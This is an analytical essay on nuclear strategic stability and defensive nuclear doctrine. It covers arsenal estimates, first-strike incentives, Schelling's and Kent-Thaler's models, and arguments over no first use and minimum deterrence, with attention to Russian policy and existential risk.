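# Strategic stability and defensive nuclear doctrine as ways to reduce existential risk, with attention to Russia

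## Nuclear forces, first strikes and existential risk: the background

Strategic stability is a relationship between nuclear-armed rivals in which neither has an incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. One proposed way to secure it is a strictly defensive nuclear strategy, in which a state declares that its nuclear weapons serve only to deter or answer a nuclear attack, and builds, aims and handles them accordingly. Advocates expect this policy to make nuclear war less likely, including wars that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Critics expect it to weaken deterrence and so lead to wars that would otherwise not have started.

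Russia owns about 45 percent of the world's usable warheads and calls its policy one of deterrence, yet it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for nuclear use that Moscow published in 2024, including a purely conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or its ally Belarus.

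### Weapons and the ways to deliver them

Strategic nuclear weapons are, roughly, the long-range ones. *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives the American definition, which covers long-range missiles based on US territory or on submarines, and heavy bombers that could threaten Soviet targets from bases in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, most analysts distinguish nonstrategic or "tactical" weapons by their shorter range and usually smaller explosive yield. These weapons are usually meant to hit military targets on or near a battlefield.

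The line between strategic and tactical, or nonstrategic, nuclear weapons is blurry. Yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to a thousand tons of TNT, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts the American B61-12 bomb, with a yield of up to 50 kilotons, as strategic when it is meant for a B-2 bomber and as nonstrategic when it is meant for an F-16 fighter. Some American submarines carry an 8-kiloton warhead on a missile that can cross an ocean. China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, whatever their range. So "tactical" describes the job a planner has in mind more than the size of the explosion.

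Since the early 1960s, the United States has kept a "triad" of strategic delivery vehicles: land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Russia has the same three. Stability depends most on how well each would survive an attack.

A missile in a silo can launch within minutes, but the silo cannot move, and an enemy with satellites knows where it is. A missile on a truck can leave its garrison and hide, though it is easier to destroy if the enemy finds it. Submarines are the hardest targets when they are at sea, but they are easy to hit in port. Bombers are slow and vulnerable on the ground, but unlike missiles, they can be called back after they are launched.

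The two largest nuclear powers deploy their strategic warheads differently. The United States keeps all 400 of its land-based missiles in silos, with one warhead each, and has more than half of its deployed strategic warheads at sea. Russia has about half of its deployed warheads on land-based missiles, some in silos and some on mobile launchers.

### How many warheads, and where they are

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The standard public estimates of their arsenals come from Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, who also write the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The figures below are theirs for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while stored warheads are in depots, and crews would have to prepare and load them before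 firing them.

| | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| All nine states | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' web page, gives 3,912 deployed warheads, which leaves out about 100 American bombs at bases in Europe. The two counts otherwise agree, but largely the same people made both, so neither independently confirms the other. According to the page, the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and the number of usable warheads has begun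 to rise.

Russia's stored warheads include about 1,794 nonstrategic ones, its entire shorter-range arsenal. This is the least certain figure in the Russian row, because nearly every launcher for these weapons can also fire conventional munitions, so analysts cannot determine the number of warheads by counting launchers. Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate after the US military command responsible for nuclear forces said in March 2026 that Russia had "up to 2,000" such warheads. Estimates of Russia's strategic forces are more reliable, but they are becoming less so because Russia last released treaty data in September 2022 and the treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

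The Chinese figures are even less certain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to new missile silos. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030, which may happen, but American forecasts of Chinese warheads have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still estimated a total in the low 200s. The figure of 34 deployed warheads is an inference based partly on what US officials have said in private about Chinese submarine patrols.

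### First use, first strike and the ability to answer

First use means being the first in a conflict to use any nuclear weapon, on any scale. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. The two are often confused. If a losing army fires one small nuclear weapon at an advancing tank column, that is first use but not a first strike, because it leaves the enemy's missiles untouched. A first strike could conceivably begin without nuclear weapons. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter on arms control from a Russian think tank, lists nuclear forces and their early-warning systems among the targets that conventional missiles, drones and cyberattacks can now hit, although it judges that such attacks would disrupt those forces more readily than destroy them.

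The standard protection against a first strike is a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive the attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. These forces don't need to be large. Britain normally has a single submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads, and relies on it being nearly impossible to find, so that it could retaliate even if an attacker destroyed the rest of Britain's nuclear forces.

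Counterforce is the practice of targeting the other side's nuclear forces and their command rather than cities and industry. Its defenders point out that it threatens fewer civilians and might limit the damage a war does at home, since destroyed warheads cannot be launched. But a strike on a silo achieves something only while the missile is still inside, so counterforce weapons are most useful to the side that fires first. A rival cannot easily tell whether a country with such weapons intends to wait.

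Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. According to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*, NATO describes the strategic forces of the United States, Britain and France as the "supreme guarantee" of security for its 32 members. Japan, South Korea and Australia also rely on the United States for protection. A country's threat to risk its own cities to defend an ally is harder to believe than a threat to avenge an attack on those cities. The worry grows when the ally fears a conventional invasion, because the promise may then amount to a promise to use nuclear weapons first. Much of the resistance to strictly defensive policies comes from this concern about protecting allies.

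### Four routes to nuclear war

Çeliker (2026) reported in *ABD-Çin-Rusya zirvesi dünyadaki nükleer silah envanterini gündeme getirdi* that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, affirmed that nuclear war has no winner and must never be fought, and promised talks on nuclear risks. Leaders can be sincere in such a statement and still end up in a nuclear war, because only one of the usual routes to nuclear war begins with a premeditated decision to start one.

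That route is surprise attack, a first strike launched in peacetime in the hope of catching the enemy's forces unready. One remedy is to keep forces constantly ready. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles able to launch within minutes, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. An attacker therefore can no longer count on destroying missiles in their silos before they are launched. But a government that plans to fire before the enemy's warheads land has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

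Fear of being attacked can lead a state to strike first in a crisis. Suppose two states are close to war and one sends its mobile missiles out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea. It may only be protecting them, but the other side sees preparations for an attack and, if its own forces are vulnerable, may fear losing everything by waiting. The first state can guess that its rival is thinking this way, which gives it a reason to hurry too. PIR Center describes a milder version, in which one side's steps to strengthen deterrence look threatening to the other and provoke the moves they were meant to prevent. Putting more warheads on submarines at sea reduces the incentive to strike first, since neither side then gains much by doing so. But two states with secure submarines could still fight a conventional war, and the losing side might use a nuclear weapon.

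Some governments plan for escalation. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, told a conference that an American review was looking for "rationally employable, limited options" that might favourably manage escalation. Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* interprets this as probably meaning more types of tactical weapon. The Russian PIR Center describes the belief that limited nuclear use can restore deterrence as the last stage of a flawed logic. Nobody has the evidence to settle whether it can, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever used nuclear weapons against each other.

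A pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would prevent deliberate nuclear escalation if both sides kept it. It would not prevent conventional attacks on nuclear forces, which have already happened. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the fleet had about 67 aircraft before the attacks and about 60 after them. Ukraine has also struck early-warning radars. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but in a larger war, a state that was losing its means of retaliation week by week would face growing pressure to use them pre-emptively while it still could, despite its pledge.

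The last route is accident or false alarm, through a technical fault, an unauthorised launch, or a warning system that reports missiles when there are none. To guard against these, the United States and Russia require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they authorise a launch in reply. In Russia, the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must also co-sign the president's order, according to Kristensen and colleagues. A no-first-use pledge gives little protection here, because a leader who believes a false warning thinks the enemy has already fired.

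A surer safeguard is to keep warheads away from missiles, as China does with nearly all of its own. In peacetime, this nearly rules out starting a nuclear war by accident. In a crisis, though, the country has to move the warheads from depots to the missiles, and an enemy who sees the convoys has a reason to attack before they arrive. This can make the first days of a confrontation more dangerous, unless enough weapons are already safely hidden.

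### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe does grave harm across the world, for example by killing hundreds of millions of people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, even over several centuries.

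The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for caring about the difference between near-extinction and extinction in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two outcomes, but he believed the difference between the last two was far greater because only extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. One can reject this argument by denying that people who will never exist have any claim on us, but the largest wars matter greatly even if only the living count.

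Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy halves the yearly chance of a limited nuclear war that would kill a million people, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but raises the yearly chance of an all-out war that would kill a billion from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. On average, the first effect would save 5,000 lives a year and the second would cause 100,000 deaths a year, not counting the effect on future generations.

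Whether a nuclear war could be existential is unsettled. The effective altruism community tries to rank the world's problems by how much good can be done about them. Its EA Forum reference entry, *Nuclear security*, describes extinction from the direct damage of a nuclear exchange as unlikely. The greater worry is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet and harvests fail. Researchers disagree about how much soot there would be and how the climate would respond.

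If any present-day war could threaten humanity's survival, the likeliest candidate is one between Russia and the United States, which together hold about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads. This is why people concerned with existential risk pay so much attention to Russian policy. A policy's effect on limited nuclear use also matters to them, mostly because limited use could escalate. Even a single weapon fired at an airfield could start the largest war.

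## What strategic stability means and how it is measured

The standard account of how fear alone could start a nuclear war comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who developed it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual suspicion could push two rational players into a war neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes a version of the paper, Schelling (1980) compared them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

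### Two players who would rather wait

Each player in Schelling's game can attack or wait. In the table, A's result comes first and B's second.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both players, better even than a successful surprise attack. If each trusts the other to wait, neither has a reason to attack. But waiting while the other attacks is the worst result, so a player who is sure an attack is coming does better by attacking too.

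If A thinks B will attack with probability p, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5p to A on average, and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5p, so waiting is better as long as p is below 0.5. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, a player should wait only while the chance of being attacked is below 1 − h. That threshold is 50 percent when h is 0.5, as in this example, but only 10 percent when h is 0.9. Much of the later work on stability aims to keep h small, so that the side that attacks first gains little.

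Schelling found that when two fully rational players fear each other, the danger does not climb with each round of suspicion. He gave each player a known chance of attacking through madness or mistake. Fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the danger until one of these chances crosses a threshold, and then war is certain. With a chance of 0.2 on each side, both players take the risk into account and still wait. If one player's chance is 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, expecting this, attacks as well.

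The spiral returns when the players depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew that wants to be surer of catching a real attack must act on weaker evidence, so it will more often mistake seagulls for bombers. When one side feels less safe and loosens its criteria, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. That puts the other side in more danger, which tends to make it loosen its own criteria too. Both would be better off if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither can see the other's instructions to its crews. Schelling concluded that the two sides might do better to work on things they can observe, such as forces poorly suited to surprise attack.

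Strategic stability can require a side to give up one of its own capabilities. Suppose B has a 0.6 chance of attacking by mistake. Waiting is then worth 0.1 to A and attacking is worth 0.2, so A attacks. B foresees this and attacks too, and both get zero. If A clearly couldn't launch a surprise attack, attacking would be worth nothing to A, so A would wait, and B would know it. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. He argued that if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

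### Why two arsenals do not automatically deter

Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND analyst, disputed the common 1950s assumption that neither superpower could attack once both had hydrogen bombs. His 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" strongly influenced Schelling. To retaliate, a bomber force must survive the first strike, receive its orders, reach enemy territory with the fuel it has, get through the air defences and destroy its targets. A country with thousands of weapons could still fail at any of these steps. Wohlstetter concluded that a second-strike capability takes continuous, expensive work.

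Schelling illustrated the same point by saying that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 percent chance of surviving one. He distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. Gunfighters in a Western are in the first position, so each has a reason to draw early. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, they would have little reason to draw first.

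By this reasoning, the most defensive weapon would be a purely retaliatory one that is well hidden and too inaccurate to hit a missile silo, and it would kill enormous numbers of people. Because it could not disarm the enemy, its owner would gain nothing by using it early. Counterforce weapons, which target the enemy's weapons, look more humane, but they give an advantage to whoever fires first. Schelling therefore describes measures against surprise attack as protecting weapons rather than people, and the balance of terror as an exchange of hostages. A strictly defensive strategy that spares cities and also avoids threatening the enemy's missiles would need other targets, and it is not clear that threatening those would deter as well.

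### The arithmetic of silos and warheads

Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. A silo has a 0.2 chance of surviving one warhead and a 0.04 chance of surviving two, if the failures are independent. The incentive to strike first depends heavily on how many warheads each missile carries.

| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
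|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 20 | 100 |
| Warheads per silo | 2 | 1 |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 96 | 80 |
| Attacker's remaining force | 80 missiles, 800 warheads | None |
| Victim's remaining force | 4 missiles, 40 warheads | 20 missiles, 20 warheads |

With ten warheads per missile, the attacker uses a fifth of its missiles and destroys nearly all of its rival's. With one warhead per missile, it uses all its missiles and leaves its rival with 20. A smaller attack doesn't help, because each single-warhead missile destroys only 0.8 of a missile on average. The number of warheads per missile matters more here than the total, so two large forces with single-warhead missiles can be safer than two smaller forces with many warheads per missile.

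In 1983 the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles, which arms control rules counted as carrying ten warheads each. That made 3,080 warheads, almost three for each of the 1,045 land-based missiles the United States then had. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the American government called for a single warhead on each land-based missile to reduce the incentive to strike first.

However, the example overstates the temptation to strike first. The four missiles that survive in the worse case carry 40 warheads, about as many as Britain relies on for its entire deterrent at sea. The attacker would also face any submarines and bombers the victim had, and the victim might launch its missiles before the attack landed. Only a leader who was desperate, or already convinced that war was coming, would find such odds attractive, though those are the circumstances the theory is about.

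More missiles can make a first strike harder. Schelling imagined a defender who needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and an attacker whose missiles each have a 50 percent chance of destroying one of the defender's. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the defender has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. It is therefore easier to gain an advantage by cheating on a treaty when the permitted numbers are low. Schelling called the example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that disarmament can reduce stability.

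### The Kent-Thaler index

Real arsenals mix silos, submarines and bombers, so analysts needed a way to compare them. Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler published the best-known measure at RAND in 1989. Kent thought that in a crisis, leaders on both sides would compare their losses if they struck first with their losses if they struck second. He disliked the usual test of deterrence, which compared Moscow's losses after striking first with its losses if nobody struck.

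Kent's memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, which RAND published in 2008, explains the calculation. The attacker first uses some of its weapons against the other side's nuclear forces, beginning with the most rewarding targets: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. Whatever each side has left goes against the other's "value", meaning its population, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad. The damage rises more and more slowly as the number of weapons grows, because the best targets go first. The cost of the war to a side is then

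cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the other side),

with damage running from 0 to 1. The second term treats an undamaged enemy as a cost, but a smaller one than damage at home. A side that suffers 70 percent damage and inflicts 70 percent has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index combines the positions of both sides:

index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second).

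An index of 1 means striking first brings no advantage, while an index of 0 means at least one side could avoid all cost by striking first.

Two invented cases, each with identical sides, show how the index works. In the first, the side that strikes first suffers 80 percent damage and inflicts 90 percent. Its cost is 0.83, against 0.96 for the side that goes second, and the index is about 0.75. In the second case, the attacker again inflicts 90 percent damage but suffers only 20 percent. The costs are 0.23 and 1.14, and the index falls to 0.04. The weight of 0.3 is a judgement, but raising it to 1 would change the two index values only slightly, to 0.67 and 0.03. War would be a disaster for the side struck first in both cases, but a frightened leader could hope to save much more by striking first in the second case.

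The method indicated that neither superpower could gain much by striking first in the late Cold War, even when forces were at their everyday level of alert. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability by itself and could reduce it, since the type and posture of the forces mattered more. For example, a treaty that cut the number of submarines without keeping a larger share of them at sea would remove some of the weapons that were hardest to destroy. Kent acknowledges in his RAND memoir that some cheating on a treaty could help stability, because an enemy cannot target missiles it cannot find.

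By the same calculation, it is better to put forces on alert early in a crisis, because an alert lowers the reward for striking first. But an alert can also raise the suspicion that someone is about to strike, and the index measures only the reward. Kent distinguished first-strike stability, which depends on the forces, from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, bad information and misjudged intentions. He did not believe anyone could quantify crisis stability.

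Missile defence produced the most disputed result. Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk considered a case in which each side could intercept 3,800 warheads. If the United States struck first, the Soviet defence would stop all 1,500 of its silo-killing warheads, and 3,200 of the 7,000 Soviet warheads fired in reply would get through. If the Soviet Union struck first, enough of its 5,000 silo-killers would get through to leave the United States with 3,800 warheads, all of which the Soviet defence could stop. Moscow would survive the missile exchange only if it struck first. Very large defences on both sides would remove this incentive, but the two countries would have to pass through the dangerous intermediate levels to build them. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences against the other superpower's missiles would generally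 erode stability, although a smaller system against accidental launches or attacks by third countries might not.

A high index does not guarantee safety or fairness. If only one side has a nearly perfect shield, that side suffers little whether it strikes first or second, and the other side suffers terribly either way. Neither gains much by striking first, so the score is high, though the defenceless country would probably not consider its position stable. The index also leaves out the possibility that a leader uses one weapon to frighten an opponent, which may be the more likely way for a war to begin.

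### One term, several meanings

Washington and Moscow came closest to an agreed definition in June 1990, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement on future arms talks. It linked strategic stability to removing incentives for a nuclear first strike. The two governments named three ways to do this: making forces more survivable, reducing the concentration of warheads on missiles and bombers, and finding an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. The first two follow from the silo example. The third left room for the quarrel over missile defence because the word "appropriate" is so vague.

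Agreement on the words did not last. Three decades later the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, was urging the United States to settle what it meant by stability at home before discussing it with Moscow. Edward Warner, who represented the US secretary of defense in the New START talks, distinguished three uses, which Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, sets out from narrow to broad:

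- the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force;
- the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- a regional or global order in which states live in peace and harmony.

James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues for an even narrower definition than the first, in which a relationship is stable if neither side sees a reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. "Posture" covers everything from firing weapons to building new ones, so the same fear links crisis stability with arms race stability. That fear might lead a state to launch within minutes, or to order an alert within days, as China's defence minister did in October 1969 when he expected a Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, it might lead a state to move weapons. Nikita Khrushchev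 sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had studied a first strike in 1961. Over years, the fear might lead a state to build a larger arsenal.

Under the narrow definition, if Russia used a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war, this would not count as a failure of strategic stability, because the motive would not be fear of a nuclear attack. Acton accepts this awkward consequence because different motives need different remedies. Better-protected missiles and reliable warning reduce the fear of being struck first, but they don't help a state that is losing a conventional war. That state might need stronger conventional forces or an agreement to limit its neighbour's. Remedies can also conflict. Some American strategists want rivals to fear a disarming strike, because they expect this fear to deter conventional aggression and so make nuclear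 war less likely overall. We couldn't state this trade-off clearly if "stability" meant the absence of every reason for first use.

Christopher Ford, later a senior official at the US State Department, argued for a broader definition, under which the world is strategically stable when no power has a significant incentive to improve its position relative to another by using armed force directly against it. This is close to Warner's second sense. Its advantage is that it covers war between great powers, which is what people most want to prevent, and most plausible nuclear wars would grow out of a conventional one. But because it takes in politics, economics and every kind of weapon, it gives little help in deciding how many warheads to put on a missile. Acton's definition is better for such questions, though it is not a full account of how nuclear war might begin.

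Russian officials have used the term in more than one of these senses. Around 2013 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused further nuclear cuts unless the talks covered everything that affected strategic stability, including missile defence, non-nuclear strategic weapons and imbalances in conventional forces. As Acton points out, the first two fit a narrow definition, because Moscow feared that they could threaten the survival of its nuclear forces. The silo example shows why planners worry most about the two together. A defence that can stop 40 warheads is nearly useless against an intact force of 1,000, but it could stop the whole retaliation of a country with only 40 left after a first strike. Precise conventional missiles might carry out part of that strike.

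How far Russia's fear is justified is a technical question, and the United States could answer that no existing system comes close to justifying it. Still, these weapons are hard to exclude from the definition. Acton himself includes conventional weapons that can destroy nuclear forces, and Ukraine's drones have since damaged Russian strategic bombers. The general balance of conventional forces differs because a weaker army may give Russia a reason to rely on nuclear threats, but does not by itself expose Russian missiles to attack. A Western negotiator can therefore accept Russia's complaint about these weapons and still reject its complaint about the general balance, even when Moscow presents them together.

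### Doubts about stability as a goal

A more basic objection is that Schelling, who founded the theory, also recommended its opposite. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines a memo Schelling wrote in July 1961, when Moscow was threatening the Western position in Berlin. Schelling advised that any nuclear weapons used in a conflict over Berlin should be used to raise the risk facing Soviet leaders, with the destruction of the target "incidental" to the message. John F. Kennedy read the memo, and his national security adviser noted that it had made a deep impression. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to strike first in earnest.

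Neighbouring chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict* contain both lines of thought. Just before he analyses the fear of surprise attack, Schelling explains how to exploit the danger of an unintended war. A state that could not credibly threaten all-out war might create a one-in-twenty chance of it and let the enemy decide whether to go on. Similarly, a passenger in a rowing boat who threatens to drown everyone is hard to believe, but is taken more seriously once he starts rocking the boat.

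The two ideas are partly compatible. Rocking a boat to pressure the other passenger works only if both would drown. If one could save himself by throwing the other overboard, the rocking would give him a reason to do it at once. Secure second-strike forces therefore allow a state to use the risk of war as pressure without immediately provoking a first strike. The two ideas still conflict, because the tactic needs a real chance of catastrophe and good crisis management tries to remove that chance. A state that ran a one-in-twenty risk of general war in each of ten separate crises would also have about a 40 percent chance of at least one such war. Anyone concerned mainly with the very largest wars has reason to want much less of this kind of bargaining, even if states lose some influence.

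Gavin also thinks that Schelling's generation misread history. They feared a repeat of Pearl Harbor, but Japan's attack in 1941 followed a long diplomatic confrontation that both governments knew would probably end in war. They thought mobilisation timetables had forced unwilling governments into war in 1914, whereas most historians now see deliberate political decisions. Gavin finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or arms races have been the main causes of modern wars. If he is right, the characteristics of weapons matter less than what governments want to do with them.

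Acton, writing earlier against similar critics, conceded most of this. He accepted that politics drives countries into crises, and he did not claim that vulnerable missiles would start a war between states that had no quarrel. He argued that in a severe crisis, no state should feel pressed to fire out of fear that the other side is about to. Khrushchev's deployment of missiles to Cuba is some evidence that this fear can influence governments, although it was only one of his motives and he stopped well short of war. No state has used nuclear weapons because it feared an imminent nuclear attack. That is reassuring, but few crises could have tested the theory, and pre-nuclear history is a poor guide to weapons that can destroy a country's means of retaliation within an hour.

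Nuclear stability may also encourage limited wars. Payne (2021) describes the Cold War expectation that if both societies remained vulnerable to nuclear retaliation, neither side would dare to use nuclear weapons first or take highly provocative steps. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that the second part of this might be wrong, because a state may feel safer starting a limited war if neither side can rationally begin an all-out one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. It is a possible drawback of secure arsenals, but it does not show that vulnerable forces would be better. Vulnerable forces might lead to fewer limited wars but a greater chance that one of them ends in a nuclear exchange.

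Strategic stability can leave allies less protected. The United States could have deterred an attack on its own territory with a modest retaliatory force. But it had also promised to defend West Germany, partly so that the Germans would not build nuclear weapons themselves, and the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces in Europe. According to Gavin, this promise led Washington to seek some nuclear advantage and to keep the option of striking first, both of which worked against stability with Moscow. Kent also recognised that the more his index improved, the less the Soviet Union had to fear that an invasion of Western Europe would escalate out of control. Acton responds to this conflict by treating stability as one goal among several. That is reasonable, but it is incompatible with the claim that stability should be the overriding test of nuclear policy.

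Critics also point out that the Soviet leadership never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal. It prepared to fight a nuclear war and kept building missiles long after it could be sure of retaliating. Acton argues that this made stability more important, because a government that plans to pre-empt an attack must be able to believe that its opponent sees no advantage in launching one. The most useful measures also did not depend on Soviet agreement. The United States unilaterally put missiles on submarines in the 1960s. For most of the Cold War, these missiles were very hard to destroy but too inaccurate to threaten Soviet silos.

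## The case for a strictly defensive nuclear strategy

A strictly defensive nuclear strategy has no agreed definition. China and Russia both call their policies defensive, but China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, while Russia reserves the right to do so. Western proposals have names such as "deterrence-only", "minimum deterrence" and "no first use", and they overlap but are not identical. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) sets out one of the most detailed proposals for the United States. *The Utility of Nuclear Weapons and the Strategy of No-First-Use*, an essay Steven Miller wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center around 2002, describes what any state would have to change to make a no-first-use pledge meaningful. Six components recur in this literature.

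| Component | What the state does | What it gives up | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | Declares that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack | Nuclear threats against invasion or against chemical or biological attack | The declaration, and whether officials contradict it |
| No first use | Promises never to use them first, and takes first use out of war plans and exercises | Escalating to avoid defeat, and pre-empting a nuclear attack | The promise and some exercises, but not the plans |
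| Survivable forces that cannot disarm the other side | Hides a modest force and stops targeting enemy missiles | Damage limitation | Numbers and types of weapon, but not their targets |
| No launch on warning | Waits for an attack to land before replying | Any missiles the attack destroys | Whether warheads are stored apart from missiles |
| No battlefield or forward-based weapons | Retires short-range weapons and brings others home | Small nuclear options near the front, and a visible sign of commitment to allies | Empty depots and bases, especially with inspections |
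| Restraint in missile defence and conventional counterforce | Limits interceptors and the conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces | Some protection, and some conventional options | Interceptor sites and radars, but not what a conventional missile is for |

Miller concluded that a state serious about no first use should have little or no capacity to use nuclear weapons first. Otherwise a suspicious rival has only a promise to rely on, because satellites can photograph a submarine in port but nobody outside the government can read its target list. His most extreme example was Japan, which has the expertise, delivery systems and fissile material to build nuclear weapons within weeks or months, and which nobody fears will use them first. However, two enemies in Japan's position might race to assemble weapons in a crisis, and whichever finished first would briefly be the only one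 of the two with nuclear weapons.

### Sole purpose and no first use

Panda and Narang (2021), in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, argue that a sole purpose declaration explains why a state has nuclear weapons, while a no-first-use pledge is a promise about when it will use them. A state could declare a sole purpose and still use nuclear weapons first, just as someone who owns a car solely to drive to work might one day drive it to the emergency room. A no-first-use pledge rules out such exceptions. Many advocates nonetheless treat the two policies as the same, and Holdren (2020), in *The overwhelming case for no first use*, defines one in terms of the other.

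How far a sole-purpose declaration limits first use depends on its wording. Before he became president, Joe Biden said that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. Panda and Narang think this comes close to no first use because it mentions retaliation. They prefer a declaration that mentions only deterrence, which leaves a president more flexibility. If North Korea started moving warheads to its missile sites and American intelligence expected a launch, a president could threaten to destroy the missiles with nuclear weapons and argue that the threat served to deter a nuclear attack. That flexibility may reassure Seoul and Tokyo, but it is a defect in a strictly defensive strategy because a nuclear-armed rival fears a strike on its missiles more than anything else.

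Albert Einstein wrote in 1947 that deterrence should be the only purpose of the American nuclear stockpile. This "sole purpose" policy still has no agreed precise meaning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its *What Is the Sole Purpose of U.S. Nuclear Weapons?* warns that declaring such a policy could be mere rhetoric unless the president also issues directives that change war plans and forces. The Biden administration did not adopt the policy.

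Panda and Narang point out that even a firm no-first-use pledge may leave unclear whether a state can fire after an enemy launch but before any weapon has exploded. A strictly defensive strategy therefore needs a separate commitment not to launch on warning, because the warning could be a false alarm.

### Minimum deterrence

Minimum deterrence is the idea that a small, secure force able to inflict unacceptable damage is enough to deter a nuclear attack. In *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009) urged the United States to abandon counterforce and adopt a version of minimum deterrence. Hans Kristensen explained in Ploughshares' *Report calls for changes to U.S. nuclear planning* that war planners would then no longer have to seek an advantage in a nuclear exchange or try to limit the damage to their own country.

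Estimates of the force required vary widely. The critique *Minimum Deterrence Promise of Effectiveness* cites one proposal that requires only the ability to destroy ten cities. A group of US Air Force scholars and officers suggested 311 weapons and defended that figure in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010). Blair and colleagues arrived at 640 deployed warheads.

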